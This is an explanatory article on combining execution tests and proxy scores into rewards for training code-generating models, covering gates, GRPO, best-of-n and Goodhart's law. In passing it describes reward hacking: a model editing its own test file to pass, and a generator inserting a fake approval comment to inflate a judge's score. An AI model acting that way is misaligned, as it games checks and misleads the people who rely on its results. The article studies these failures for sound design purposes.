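# Test gates and proxy scores in reward formulas for generated code and other artifacts

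## How generated artifacts are scored and how scores train a model

An artifact is a generated output that a computer can run or render, such as a program, a patch for existing software, a web page or a suite of tests. The generator is the language model that produces it. Once a computer has run or rendered an artifact, it can compare the result with what someone wanted. Developers give artifacts numerical scores to pick the best of several candidates and to train the generator so that its later candidates score higher. When there are several scores, the developer also has to combine them into a single number, the reward, and how the developer combines them affects what the generator learns.

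Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of customer records by surname, keeping customers who share a surname in their original order. A developer can score the function in at least four ways. Unit tests run it on prepared lists and compare its output with the right answer. Checks like these, which run an artifact and compare its behaviour with what is expected, are execution tests. A judge model, a second language model instructed to rate code, can read the function and give it a mark out of ten. A style checker, or linter, counts departures from conventions on naming, layout and complexity. A small program can also measure how closely the function resembles a reference solution. The judge's mark, the style count and the similarity are proxy scores, measurable stand-ins for qualities such as readability or good design that nobody can measure directly.

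The simplest reward uses only the tests. In its standard form, given in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the program returns the expected output on every test input and 0 otherwise, so a program that fails one test in a hundred gets 0. This definition assumes an ideal test suite, which real projects do not have.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and groups rewards by source into compilers and tests, comparisons with a reference, and learned evaluators such as judge models. A test suite is deterministic and does not depend on any model, whereas a learned evaluator's scores can drift when its underlying model changes. Tests are also proxies in a broad sense. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every verifier only approximates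 what the user intended. The narrower usage, in which proxy scores exclude tests, is still useful because a failed test identifies a specific input on which the function went wrong, while a low rating from a judge does not.

### Why designers add proxy scores

Tests only check behaviour on the inputs they include. A sorting function can pass all its tests and still be slow or hard to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and collects earlier measurements of problems that tests miss. In one, static analysers (tools that inspect code without running it) found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. In another, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written solutions to the same problems. Both figures come from models that newer ones have long since replaced.

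*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. It tells coding agents only what the software should do, then runs two hidden test suites on their code, one for function and one for security. Six frontier agents passed the functional suite on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both suites on only 25.1%. If an importer lets a crafted archive write files outside the target directory, for example, functional tests that use only ordinary archives will not reveal the flaw.

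This partly supports using more tests rather than proxy scores, since Wu and colleagues also measured security by execution, replaying attacks against the running program. But someone has to write those attacks. Five security experts, helped by an AI agent, rewrote the test suites for every vulnerability from the public collection. Running an existing scanner or asking a judge model takes much less work.

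Human reviewers also reject a lot of code that passes its tests. The research organisation METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches from AI agents, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that roughly half of the test-passing AI patches would not have been merged. Some rejections cited code quality, such as verbosity or disregard for the project's standards. Others cited patches that did not fix the problem or that broke other code, faults that the tests had missed. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to a reviewer, so the share rejected may well be lower for current agents in normal use.

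The limits of pass/fail tests are easier to see with web pages. A page can load without errors and still have broken animations or an ugly layout. The Qwen Team scored pages against checklists that averaged 25.9 items per task. Only 37.7% of the items concerned function, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical matters.

Pass/fail results are also coarse. A generator that almost never solves a task receives mostly zeros, which researchers call a sparse reward, and it gets the same zero whether the function mishandled one tie or did not compile. Masud and colleagues describe several systems that add similarity scores or step-by-step feedback, and they advise designers to keep the reward anchored to the final tests. One system in their survey, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only when the code passes. This makes the tests a hard gate, a pass/fail condition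 that removes all credit from the proxy scores when an artifact fails it.

Adding proxy scores gives a finer signal about more qualities, but it also brings considerable noise and bias. Kadam cites a benchmark on which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. In another study, every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or extra comments. Security scanners also give different results on the same generated code. One flagged 28% to 46% of programs, and another flagged 9.1% to 17%.

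### Choosing among finished candidates

Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged. The developer draws n artifacts for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The method performs well for something so simple. Kadam compared it with other techniques on four models at equal budgets of model calls, using a ranker that gave weight to a static analyser's findings. The other techniques included prompting for good code, planning before writing, self-revision, adding a second agent as reviewer, and retrieving outside material. On measures that the ranker did not optimise, best-of-n matched or beat these techniques in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

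Selected outputs can also serve as training data. The Qwen Team sampled four web pages per prompt from a generator, had an automated judge click through each page and choose among them, and trained the generator further on the selected pages. The generator's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

Even without training, selection changes the distribution of outputs that reach the user. The usual measure of the change is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the starting model:

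KL(new ‖ start) = average of log( new(y) / start(y) ), over outputs y drawn from the new process

For each output, the ratio compares its probability under the new process with its probability under the starting model. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the new process concentrates on outputs that the starting model seldom produced. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the result. Developers watch it because a small value implies that most of the starting model's abilities have survived.

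For best-of-n, much of the literature takes the distance to be log(n) − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their toy case carries over to the sorting task. If a generator can write only two functions, one right and one wrong, with equal probability, best-of-four returns the wrong one only when all four draws are wrong, which happens one time in sixteen. The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, while the true distance is 0.46. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because selection can at most return the right function every time.

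### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator produces artifacts, a scoring program returns a reward for each, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-reward outputs more likely and the low-reward ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, judges each sample against others that the generator drew for the same prompt. Some older methods train a second network, a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and uses the group's average instead. The advantage of sample i is

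A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token of the sample receives that value. A positive advantage pushes the sample's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size sets how hard.

Suppose that the generator writes four versions of the sorting function. The table runs two different rewards through the formula.

| Version | Result | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
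|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calls the language's built-in sort | passes every test | 1 | +1.73 | +1.0 | +1.63 |
| B: merge sort with one wrong comparison sign | fails the test on shared surnames | 0 | −0.58 | −0.3 | −0.10 |
| C: assumes at least one record | crashes on an empty list | 0 | −0.58 | −0.6 | −0.50 |
| D: lacks a closing bracket | does not compile | 0 | −0.58 | −1.0 | −1.03 |

With the pass/fail reward, the group mean is 0.25. Version A is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, which is 0.433, so A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. Some implementations divide by three instead of four inside the square root, which gives +1.5 for A and −0.5 for the others. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.

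The advantages depend only on how the samples in a group compare with one another, so adding ten points to every reward or doubling every reward would leave them unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a lone success count for more. If two of the four versions had passed, each would have received an advantage of only +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias towards prompts with little variation in correctness, but notes that dropping the division gives less weight to the rare successes on hard prompts. Groups are usually larger than four, and *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question. Standard GRPO also adds a penalty on the KL distance to keep the generator near its starting point.

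The graded reward in the table comes from an earlier system, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which assigned −1 to a program that does not compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails any test and +1 to one that passes them all. *CodeRL* used a different training algorithm, but in GRPO the same levels would separate the three failures that the pass/fail reward scores the same. Training would then barely raise or lower the probability of Version B, which is one character from correct. The extra detail comes entirely from running the code. Le and colleagues decided against also rewarding similarity to the reference solution because such scores correlate poorly with correctness.

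### PPOCoder, an early additive reward

A year later Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept CodeRL's four levels and did add similarity. At the end of each program, their system, PPOCoder, computes

reward = test or compiler result + syntax-tree match + data-flow match − β × KL penalty

The syntax-tree match is the share of sub-trees in the reference solution's syntax tree that also appear in the generated program's. The data-flow match is the equivalent share for links that show which variable's value comes from which other variable. Both range from 0 to 1. When a task has no unit tests, the first term is +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it does not. Shojaee and colleagues gave two reasons for adding the other terms. Compiler feedback arrives only once, after the last token, and is too sparse to guide training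 well. Without the KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, the generator can also drift far from what it learned in pre-training.

The design improved the measures it targeted. In Python function completion, where the reward used the compiler but no tests, the share of outputs that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while exact matches with the original code barely moved, from 42.61% to 42.63%. On programming problems with unit tests, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 1.30% to 1.74%, compared with 1.71% for CodeRL. An ablation switched reward terms on and off for Java-to-Python translation. The compiler signal alone helped a little, and all the terms together did best. But the ablation measured compilation rate, so it cannot show whether the similarity terms made programs more correct.

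Rewards with several components remain in use. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) reports a gain of 19.3 percentage points over the model before reinforcement learning, measured on a benchmark of short Python problems. This comparison does not show how much a reward from tests alone would have achieved.

The four sorting functions show what can go wrong with a plain sum. Let the reference solution be a hand-written merge sort. Version B differs from it by one comparison sign, so its syntax-tree match might be 0.95 and its data-flow match 1.0. Version A calls the built-in sort and shares almost no structure with the reference, say 0.1 on each measure. Leaving the KL penalty aside, B earns −0.3 + 0.95 + 1.0 = 1.65 and A earns 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The wrong function outranks the right one, in best-of-n selection and in GRPO alike. The cause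 is in the ranges: passing the tests instead of failing one is worth 1.3, while the two similarity terms can contribute up to 2. (With the compiler-only signal the gap is 2, so a program that does not compile could at best draw level.)

A generator under training will move towards whatever gets the highest reward, which here includes copying the reference's structure instead of sorting correctly. Under Goodhart's law, which covers several mechanisms, a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. This can happen without training. When Kadam used the analyser-weighted ranker for best-of-n selection, correctness on hidden tests fell as the number of candidates grew, on both of the Gemma models tested.

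## What a hard gate does to a weighted score

In the sorting example, the wrong function outranked the right one because the similarity terms together could add more to the score than passing the tests did. A designer can prevent this by giving the tests a larger weight or by changing how the formula combines the scores. For some choices of numbers, the two remedies rank artifacts identically. They can produce different rankings when a proxy score is allowed to be negative, the tests give partial credit, or an artifact has to pass several checks.

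Let T be 1 if an artifact passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Let s_1 to s_n be its proxy scores, each between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a positive weight w_T for the tests and positive weights w_1 to w_n for the proxies. Two abbreviations keep the formulas short:

P = w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n

W = w_1 + … + w_n

P is the credit the artifact's proxy scores would add to a plain sum, and W is the largest possible value of P.

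### Five formulas

A weighted sum adds the test result and the proxy credit:

R = w_T·T + P

A full gate multiplies the proxy credit by the test result, so a failing artifact earns nothing:

R = T·P

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to train a model to fix bugs with the small edits that human programmers make. The only proxy score is a second network's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the fix.

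A pass-only bonus gives credit for passing and adds the proxy credit on top:

R = w_T·T + T·P

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes. The full gate and the pass-only bonus are both hard gates, because failing removes all proxy credit under either.

A soft gate multiplies the proxy credit by p, the share of tests that the artifact passes:

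R = w_T·T + p·P

A banded score gives failing and passing artifacts separate ranges and lets the proxies decide the position within each:

R = −α + 2α·(P/W) if T = 0

R = 1 − β + 2β·(P/W) if T = 1

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives failing artifacts a reward between −α and α, and passing ones a reward between 1 − β and 1 + β. It rescales the proxy scores within each group of samples to fill these ranges, instead of dividing by W. The paper allows α and β to be as large as 1, but the ranges are separate only if α + β is less than 1. With both at 0.6, the best failing artifact would get 0.6 and the worst passing one 0.4.

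### When a failing artifact outranks a passing one

In a weighted sum, a failing artifact earns only its proxy credit, P_fail. A passing one earns w_T + P_pass. The failing artifact therefore wins whenever

P_fail − P_pass > w_T

The left side reaches its maximum, W, when the failing artifact has perfect proxy scores and the passing one has all zeros. So a weighted sum ranks every passing artifact above every failing one, whatever their proxy scores, only if w_T > W. If w_T = W, a pair at that maximum ties. If all the weights add up to 1, the tests' weight must be more than 1/2. A weighted sum with w_T ≤ W is proxy-heavy.

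Suppose the tests have weight 0.3, a judge model's score 0.3, a style score 0.2 and similarity to a reference 0.2. One sorting function fails the tests and scores 0.9 on all three proxies. Another passes and scores 0.4 on all three. The failing function gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the passing one gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. The failing function's lead of 0.5 on the proxies adds 0.35, more than the 0.3 for passing. With these weights, a failing function gets the higher reward whenever its weighted average lead on the proxies exceeds 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

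| Reward | Failing function | Passing function |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Full gate | 0 | 0.28 |
| Pass-only bonus | 0 | 0.58 |
| Soft gate, if the failing function passes 9 of 10 tests | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Banded score, α = β = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The soft gate barely ranks this pair correctly. If the failing function passed 19 of 20 tests, it would earn 0.95 × 0.63 = 0.60 and outscore the passing one. A soft gate greatly reduces the scores of artifacts that fail most tests, but barely reduces those of near misses. As the test suite grows and p can come closer to 1, the test weight that guarantees the right order approaches W, the same as for a plain sum.

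With α = β = 0.1, the banded score equals a weighted sum with a test weight of 1 and proxy weights totalling 0.2, minus a constant 0.1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change GRPO advantages, so the two scores would train a generator in exactly the same way. Tao and colleagues' version differs because it stretches the proxy scores, so the best and worst failing samples in a group end up almost 2α apart even if their original proxy scores were close.

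### What a larger test weight leaves unsolved

Meeting the condition w_T > W fixes the ranking, but failing artifacts can still receive a substantial reward. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave function a weight of 0.6 and security, measured by the static analyser Bandit, a weight of 0.4. It evaluated four versions of a small model on 20 programming problems. Three versions passed no tests, yet each averaged a reward of 0.40, all from the security term, because Bandit found no issues. Credit that every sample receives cancels out of a GRPO advantage, so it need not harm training, but it makes the average reward a poor guide to whether the programs work.

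A generator can also improve the lower-weighted score first if that score is easier to raise. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, the model learned to be brief at the expense of accuracy. They also tried length weights of 0.75 and 0.5. At either value a long correct answer outranks a short wrong one, so the condition holds. Yet with GRPO, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, moved by no more than 0.4 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

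*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book about reinforcement learning, describes training a search agent, a model that answers questions by looking things up. It attributes reward hacking to the structure of a weighted sum and argues that adjusting the weights only moves the problem elsewhere. That claim is too strong for ranking two finished answers, because a large enough test weight rules out the wrong order. It does fit what Liu and colleagues observed in training, although even they found that a small enough weight had an effect.

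### Penalties and zero scores

The proxy scores so far have all been at least zero, but many designers use penalties, such as subtracting 0.05 for each style warning. Under a full gate, a passing function with four warnings and no other proxy credit earns −0.2, while a function that does not compile earns 0, so training would push the generator away from working code. Damani and colleagues point out that their own formula would fail this way if the average proxy term were negative, because a higher pass rate would then lower the expected reward. They avoid this by using the second network's probability directly, since a probability is never negative. Its logarithm would cause the failure, because it is negative for every probability below 1.

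The pass-only bonus has some protection, because passing is worth w_T before any penalties. A passing artifact falls below a failing one only if its penalties exceed its other proxy credit by more than w_T. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* had a reward of this kind:

R = f + f·σ(f)·A

Here f measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A is credit for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. For a fully correct answer, the multiplier f·σ(f) is 0.731, so the reward is 1 + 0.731·A. A completely wrong answer gets a reward of zero, so a fully correct answer scores lower than a completely wrong one if A is less than −1.37, which could happen with large penalty weights.

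A gate also removes any penalties behind it when an attempt fails, so a wrong answer after 50 redundant searches gets the same zero as a wrong answer after one. To discourage wasteful searching in failed attempts too, the designer has to keep that penalty outside the gate.

There are at least two ways to keep penalties from reversing the order. One is to put failure below the worst possible pass. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, gave incorrect programs −1 and, in one design, gave correct programs between 0 and 1 according to their speed. The other is to turn the penalty into a multiplier. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by a length factor S and rewrites the product as

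T·S = T + T·(S − 1)

The second term is the full length penalty when T is 1 and disappears when T is 0, so T gates the penalty. As long as S stays above zero, a long correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one. If T can take values between 0 and 1, the same product becomes a soft gate.

A full gate also gives 0 to a function that passes every test but scores 0 on every proxy, the same reward as one that does not compile. The pass-only bonus solves this by setting a minimum reward for passing. *H²R* (2026), which concerns mathematical reasoning, gives a correct answer 0.6 plus up to 0.4 based on a score for the reasoning process. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, gives 0.25 for a correct answer and awards most of the remaining credit only if the response passes the gate.

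A high floor leaves less room to distinguish one passing artifact from another. Chambon and colleagues varied the floor while keeping incorrect programs at −1. When correct programs could earn between 0 and 1, the trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct program 47.6% of the time, and 24.3% of its programs were both correct and faster than half of the human solutions. When they raised the floor to 0.5, these figures fell to 46.4% and 21.4%. A reward with no floor, which scored correct but slow programs the same as wrong ones, gave 46.2% and 31.3%. Giving slow correct programs the same score as wrong ones can therefore be reasonable if the designer has little use for them.

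The tie also helps when the tests themselves are unreliable. In an experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model could edit the file containing its own tests. A program that passes only because of such an edit satisfies T = 1, and a sum continues to reward it. With the full gate, the reward fell towards zero once the second network learned to recognise these programs, whereas a floor would have kept it from falling that far. The choice between the two hard gates therefore depends partly on which score is more trustworthy. Using the pass-only bonus means assuming that a pass always has some value, while under the full gate a very low proxy score can remove almost all the reward for passing.

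### Partial test counts

Using the share of tests passed instead of a strict pass or fail makes the reward less sparse, but it also changes the arithmetic of a weighted sum. With n equally weighted tests, an artifact that fails one of them loses only w_T/n. The guarantee that a complete pass outranks every failure now requires

w_T > n·W

With ten tests, the test weight must be more than ten times the sum of the proxy weights, or about 91% of the total weight. With a hundred tests, it must be more than 99%.

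Sijwali and Saha's reward gives the functional score a weight of 0.6 and the security score a weight of 0.4. With a strict pass-or-fail functional score, these weights would rank every passing program above every failing one. But their functional score gives partial credit. It is 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that prints a wrong answer and has a perfect security score therefore earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, while one that passes every test but has the lowest security score earns 0.6. Failing one test in ten lowers the reward by only 0.024, so a program that does so can still outscore a fully correct one if its security score is just over 0.06 higher.

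Partial credit causes the same trouble if it replaces T everywhere in a gated formula. The reward then becomes p·(w_T + P). In the earlier example, the failing function, which passed 9 of 10 tests, would earn 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.84, far above the passing function's 0.58.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by using the tests as both a score and a gate. Their coding reward includes the share of tests passed, but it adds a bonus for brevity only if the program passes all of them. With weight w_T on the tests, a program that fails at least one of the n tests earns at most w_T·(n − 1)/n, while one that passes them all earns at least w_T, so the complete pass scores higher whatever the size of the bonus. In one version they also add an ungated reward for running without errors. This cannot reverse the order either, because every program that passes all its tests receives it in full.

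*What Broke & Why* argues more broadly for smooth gates, on the grounds that a hard gate destabilises training by making the reward jump at the boundary and gives no signal to an answer that is almost right. The second point is sound for the proxies, although a separate partial-credit term can supply the missing signal, as in Liu and colleagues' reward. The paper's appeal to a differentiable reward is weaker, because GRPO uses only the reward value for each sample and never differentiates the reward function, so it can use a reward with jumps. Jumps can still make the advantages noisier, since a small change in a program may change its reward a lot.

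### Several gates in a row

An artifact often has to satisfy more than one condition. Multiplying several pass/fail results gives 1 only if all of them are 1:

R = T_1·T_2·T_3·P

If a gate has three conditions and each holds half the time, independently of the others, only one artifact in eight scores above zero. The other seven tie at zero, including those that missed by one condition. If a reward required passing both the functional and the security tests in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, even the best agent would score zero on about three quarters of the tasks, although most of its programs passed the functional tests.

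The designer can instead give some credit at each gate:

R = T_1 + T_1·T_2 + T_1·T_2·T_3

A program that compiles earns 1, one that also runs without crashing earns 2, and one that also passes its tests earns 3. CodeRL's four levels follow the same order, with different gaps between the rewards. A program that fails an early check cannot make up for it by doing well on a later one.

Conditions that come in degrees can act as multipliers with a lower limit. *TEMPO* (2026), which tests language models' forecasts on past events, applies three multipliers for the quality of the reasoning behind a forecast. One depends on how much of its listed evidence the reasoning cites. A forecast that cites none of it keeps 20% of the reward, so the model can still learn from its accuracy. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a factor for each kind of undesirable reasoning step, such as redundant or erroneous steps:

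1 − λ·(share of steps of that kind)

With λ at 0.3, reasoning made up entirely of redundant steps would still keep 70% of its reward. This prevents one bad score from wiping out the others. But mild reductions compound, so three factors of 0.7 leave only 34% of the reward.

The order of the gates matters when some conditions make sense only after others. In *StructReward*, a check that the last reasoning step agrees with the stated answer can increase the credit for correct intermediate steps by up to 15%. If no intermediate step matches the reference, the check adds nothing. All of this credit counts only if the final answer is right. The reward also includes 0.10 for correct formatting, which doesn't depend on the answer. A wrong answer can therefore receive 0.10, but a right one receives at least 0.25, so right answers still score higher than wrong ones.

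### Constraints and priorities

Fan and colleagues describe correctness in their reward as a hard constraint. In optimisation, a constraint excludes candidates, so the task is to find the largest P among artifacts with T = 1. For best-of-n selection, this usually gives the same result as a hard gate. If at least one candidate passes and has a nonzero P, both methods choose the passing candidate with the highest P. If none passes, the constrained problem has no solution, and the developer knows to draw more samples or report a failure. A program that picks the highest gated score may instead return any of the failures, because they all score zero.

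A lexicographic ordering is a closer match for some of the formulas. It ranks artifacts by test result first and uses proxy scores only to break ties. A banded score with separate bands produces this order, and so does a weighted sum with w_T > W. The pass-only bonus produces it among passing artifacts but leaves all failures tied. For the soft gate, the order depends on the weights.

These priorities apply to individual artifacts. Training maximises the average reward over many artifacts, so a generator with higher proxy scores can still beat one that passes the tests more often. With the pass-only bonus and the earlier weights of 0.3 for tests and 0.7 for proxies, a generator that passes 80% of the time with proxy scores of 0.2 averages 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.14) = 0.35. One that passes only 50% of the time with proxy scores of 0.9 averages 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.63) = 0.47, even though its failing artifacts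 score zero. A passing artifact scores between 0.3 and 1.0, so higher proxy scores can compensate for a pass rate up to 3.3 times lower. With a test weight of 1 and a total bonus of 0.2, the limit would be 1.2 times.

Damani and colleagues' gate prioritizes correctness when comparing a pass with a failure, but not across the generator's output as a whole. They show that the expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by an average human-likeness score, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the expected reward unchanged. They say the gate naturally prioritizes correctness and needs no weight to balance it with human-likeness, but a designer who wants the pass rate to come first overall still has to keep the bonus small compared with the reward for passing.

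The main objection to a hard gate is that it rules out trade-offs a user might accept. One patch might close a security hole but fail one of 200 tests, which checks the exact wording of an error message, while another passes all 200 and leaves the hole open. Many maintainers would prefer the first, but if the security score is a proxy behind a hard gate, that patch gets no credit for closing the hole. A weighted sum at least allows a trade-off between tests and security, and a designer can argue about whether the weights are right.

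One reply is that trading test results against proxy scores is only as reliable as the proxy scores. Fan and colleagues point out that a learned reward is less constrained than a test result and easier to exploit. A generator that learns to raise a judge's score without improving the code could use the higher score to offset failed tests. Another reply is that the designer can build acceptable trades into the gate. Liu and colleagues' general formula adds a secondary reward whenever the primary one reaches a chosen threshold, which need not be a perfect score. The designer could also move the error-message test out of the gate, or add a test to the gate that replays the attack. This answers the objection well for trades that someone can foresee, but less well for a large test suite in which nobody knows which failures are harmless.

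Sometimes a gate is meant to stop a model from trading quality for another part of the score. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write concise test suites, and the shortest suite is an empty one. Its reward therefore gives a conciseness bonus only to eligible suites, and a suite made smaller by sacrificing quality gets no bonus.

Even with a reliable primary score, a gate can hurt the secondary goal. When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only for correct answers, their GRPO-trained model scored 53.3% on AIME, up from 50.2% without the gate but still below the 55.4% it had before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% without the gate to 29.2% with it. Someone who pays for every token might reasonably choose the ungated model.

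## Why optimising a proxy can lower the quality it stands for

The artifact that a reward formula scores higher may still be the worse one. Suppose quality means the rating a developer would give an artifact after inspecting it for as long as they liked. Any proxy score differs from quality on some artifacts. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring artifact out of many, or trains a generator on the score, therefore tends to end up with artifacts whose scores overstate their quality. Quality falls as optimisation continues only if a further condition holds, and the main theorems differ in what that condition is.

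### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often operate together.

Random error in a proxy is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, so every inexact measure is subject to it. If a judge model's mark for a function is the function's quality plus a random error, the function with the highest mark out of many is probably good, but the error probably also raised its mark, so its quality is likely to be lower than its mark.

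Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy correlates with quality. Among the functions that people normally write, shorter ones tend to be easier to read, so a style checker might penalise length. A generator that keeps shortening its functions may split a simple task into forty one-line functions that nobody can follow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

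Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect quality. Careful programmers may write more comments and handle more edge cases, so comments can predict correctness. But adding comments to a function will not make it handle an empty list. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with the length of written answers. If informative answers are both longer and better, a learned reward may favour length, and selecting answers by that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

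Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. A generator trained on a judge's marks might learn to insert a comment claiming that a senior engineer has approved the code. If it learned this only by trial and error, causal Goodhart would describe the case just as well. The distinction matters more when the generator can work out how the judge operates and plan around it.

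### Picking the best of many noisy scores

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let quality Q and error E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy be

M = Q + E

The proxy then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the artifact with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that score, 1.77, is quality.

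| Candidates | Expected proxy of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if chosen by quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between proxy and quality widens as the number of candidates grows, but quality keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of Goodhart is the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule. Here, applying it means halving every mark, which gives an accurate estimate of the winner's quality but leaves the same artifact in first place. Discounting changes the choice only if some marks are noisier than others. For example, if a judge is less reliable on long files, the developer should discount its marks for them more heavily.

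Averaging several proxies also reduces the error. If m proxies have errors with variance σ² each, and any two of those errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m

The second term shrinks as m grows, but the first, which comes from errors the proxies share, does not. With σ² = 1 and independent errors, four proxies reduce the error variance to 0.25 and raise the expected quality of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four proxies raise it only to 1.97, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05, the value that two proxies with independent errors reach. Judge models trained on similar data may well overrate the same functions, so a developer with two judges may gain more by adding a different kind of check than a third judge.

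Errors can also depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normally distributed quality and error with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high proxy score m, the expected quality is approximately

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the multiplier is one half, as before. Suppose instead that a judge tends to overrate bad code and underrate good code, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The proxy's variance is still 2, so the best of 100 still has an expected proxy score of 3.55. But the multiplier is now −0.25, so the winner's expected quality is −0.89, worse than a random pick. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem excludes this case by requiring quality to vary more than the error. A developer could detect the problem early, because the proxy correlates negatively with quality even among ordinary samples.

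When everything is normally distributed, selecting harder on a proxy that correlates positively with quality never does harm. Quality can rise and then fall only if the relationship between proxy and quality changes somewhere along the range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. Applied to code, the judge is exact about programs more than one standard deviation better or worse than average, but its scores for those in between have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the developer keeps every program that scores above 0, their average quality is 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but raising it to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because 97% of the programs above that threshold are middling ones whose scores were inflated by error.

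### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues' main theorems depend on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are an example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed. Some generator then achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting model. If quality is light-tailed, such a generator's average quality can be no better than the starting model's.

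Suppose a developer rewards a program's measured speed-up, and one program in a million triggers a timing fault that records a 10,000-fold speed-up. If the generator starts writing such programs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 10. Its KL distance from the starting model is only about 0.006, because 999 of every 1,000 outputs follow the old distribution.

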